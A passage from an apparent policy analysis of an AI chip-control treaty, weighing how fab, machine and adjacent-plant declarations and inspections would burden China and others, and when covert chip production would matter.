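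Every state can complain about at least one of these designs. If the list left out solar and LED plants, China would have 200 of the 650 listed plants, or 31 percent. If the other 450 were spread evenly over 20 countries, the chemical formula would give each of those countries four visits a year and China 13, or 14 percent of the total. A plant elsewhere would then be nearly three times as likely to be inspected as a Chinese plant. Japan and Germany might reasonably call that unfair.

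Including solar and LED plants would raise China's share of the list to about 61 percent, but the cap would limit the increase in visits to China to seven. China would have to compile a much longer list, and most of the treaty's paperwork would fall on its companies. The exemptions therefore matter more for China's consent than for its inspection burden.

The council veto in the draft by Scher and colleagues would protect the United States and China from challenge inspections, but not Malaysia or Germany, even though the inspection rules formally treat every state alike. China would probably find challenge inspections and voluntary notices the easiest designs to accept, because it could control what happened under them.

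China would probably object most to the machine list. Its thresholds come from rules that Washington and The Hague wrote to limit Chinese chipmaking, and a treaty annex full of the same codes would look like another form of export control. The worry would have some basis, because the draft treaty would give Washington the full address list of China's immersion machines, which would help American officials decide which companies to sanction. Drafters could describe the machines in physical terms, apply the same rule to plants in Arizona and Dresden, and let only the treaty body see the serial numbers.

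A trade over servicing might make the machine list more attractive to China than the plant list. China wants its lithography machines maintained, and the treaty body needs the maintenance records. Member states could agree that a declared machine may always receive parts and service if the service company reports the machine's location. The bill in Congress takes the opposite approach, and the United States would lose some of its leverage over Chinese chipmaking under such an agreement. But if China learns to maintain the machines itself, the United States will lose both the leverage and the records.

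### Whether to include adjacent plants at all

The case against including these plants is that inspectors should spend the treaty's first years looking for chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the data company Epoch AI could trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for. A government that wanted a thousand hidden chips would find it far easier to keep some of those than to make new ones in a sensor plant.

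Koopmanschap and Barten also expect hidden data centres to become undetectable before hidden fabs do. They argue that covert fabs, even if they became feasible, would be larger and easier to find than the computers that use their chips. This is persuasive for a separate factory, but a chip line inside a declared display plant would not be visible as a separate building, so its size would not help anyone find it.

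The argument for including adjacent plants gets stronger as the treaty ages. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so the unaccounted stock would lose much of its value and new production would matter more. Better algorithms would also let fewer chips do dangerous work. A thousand H100s draw about one megawatt, too little for satellites to pick out the building, and if inspectors cannot find the computers, they have to stop the chips from being made.

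Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include inspections of chip fabs and two include controls on chipmaking equipment, but none includes both. No category in their comparison covers plants in other industries. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking equipment as well as chips would strengthen control of fabs as the permitted amount of computing falls. They assessed only technical feasibility, not whether China or the United States would accept the duty.

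It is also better to start declarations early, because a register begun ten years later would miss buildings that had changed hands and machines that had moved in the meantime. Inspections can wait until the search for existing chips is further along; they also started later than declarations under the chemical treaty.
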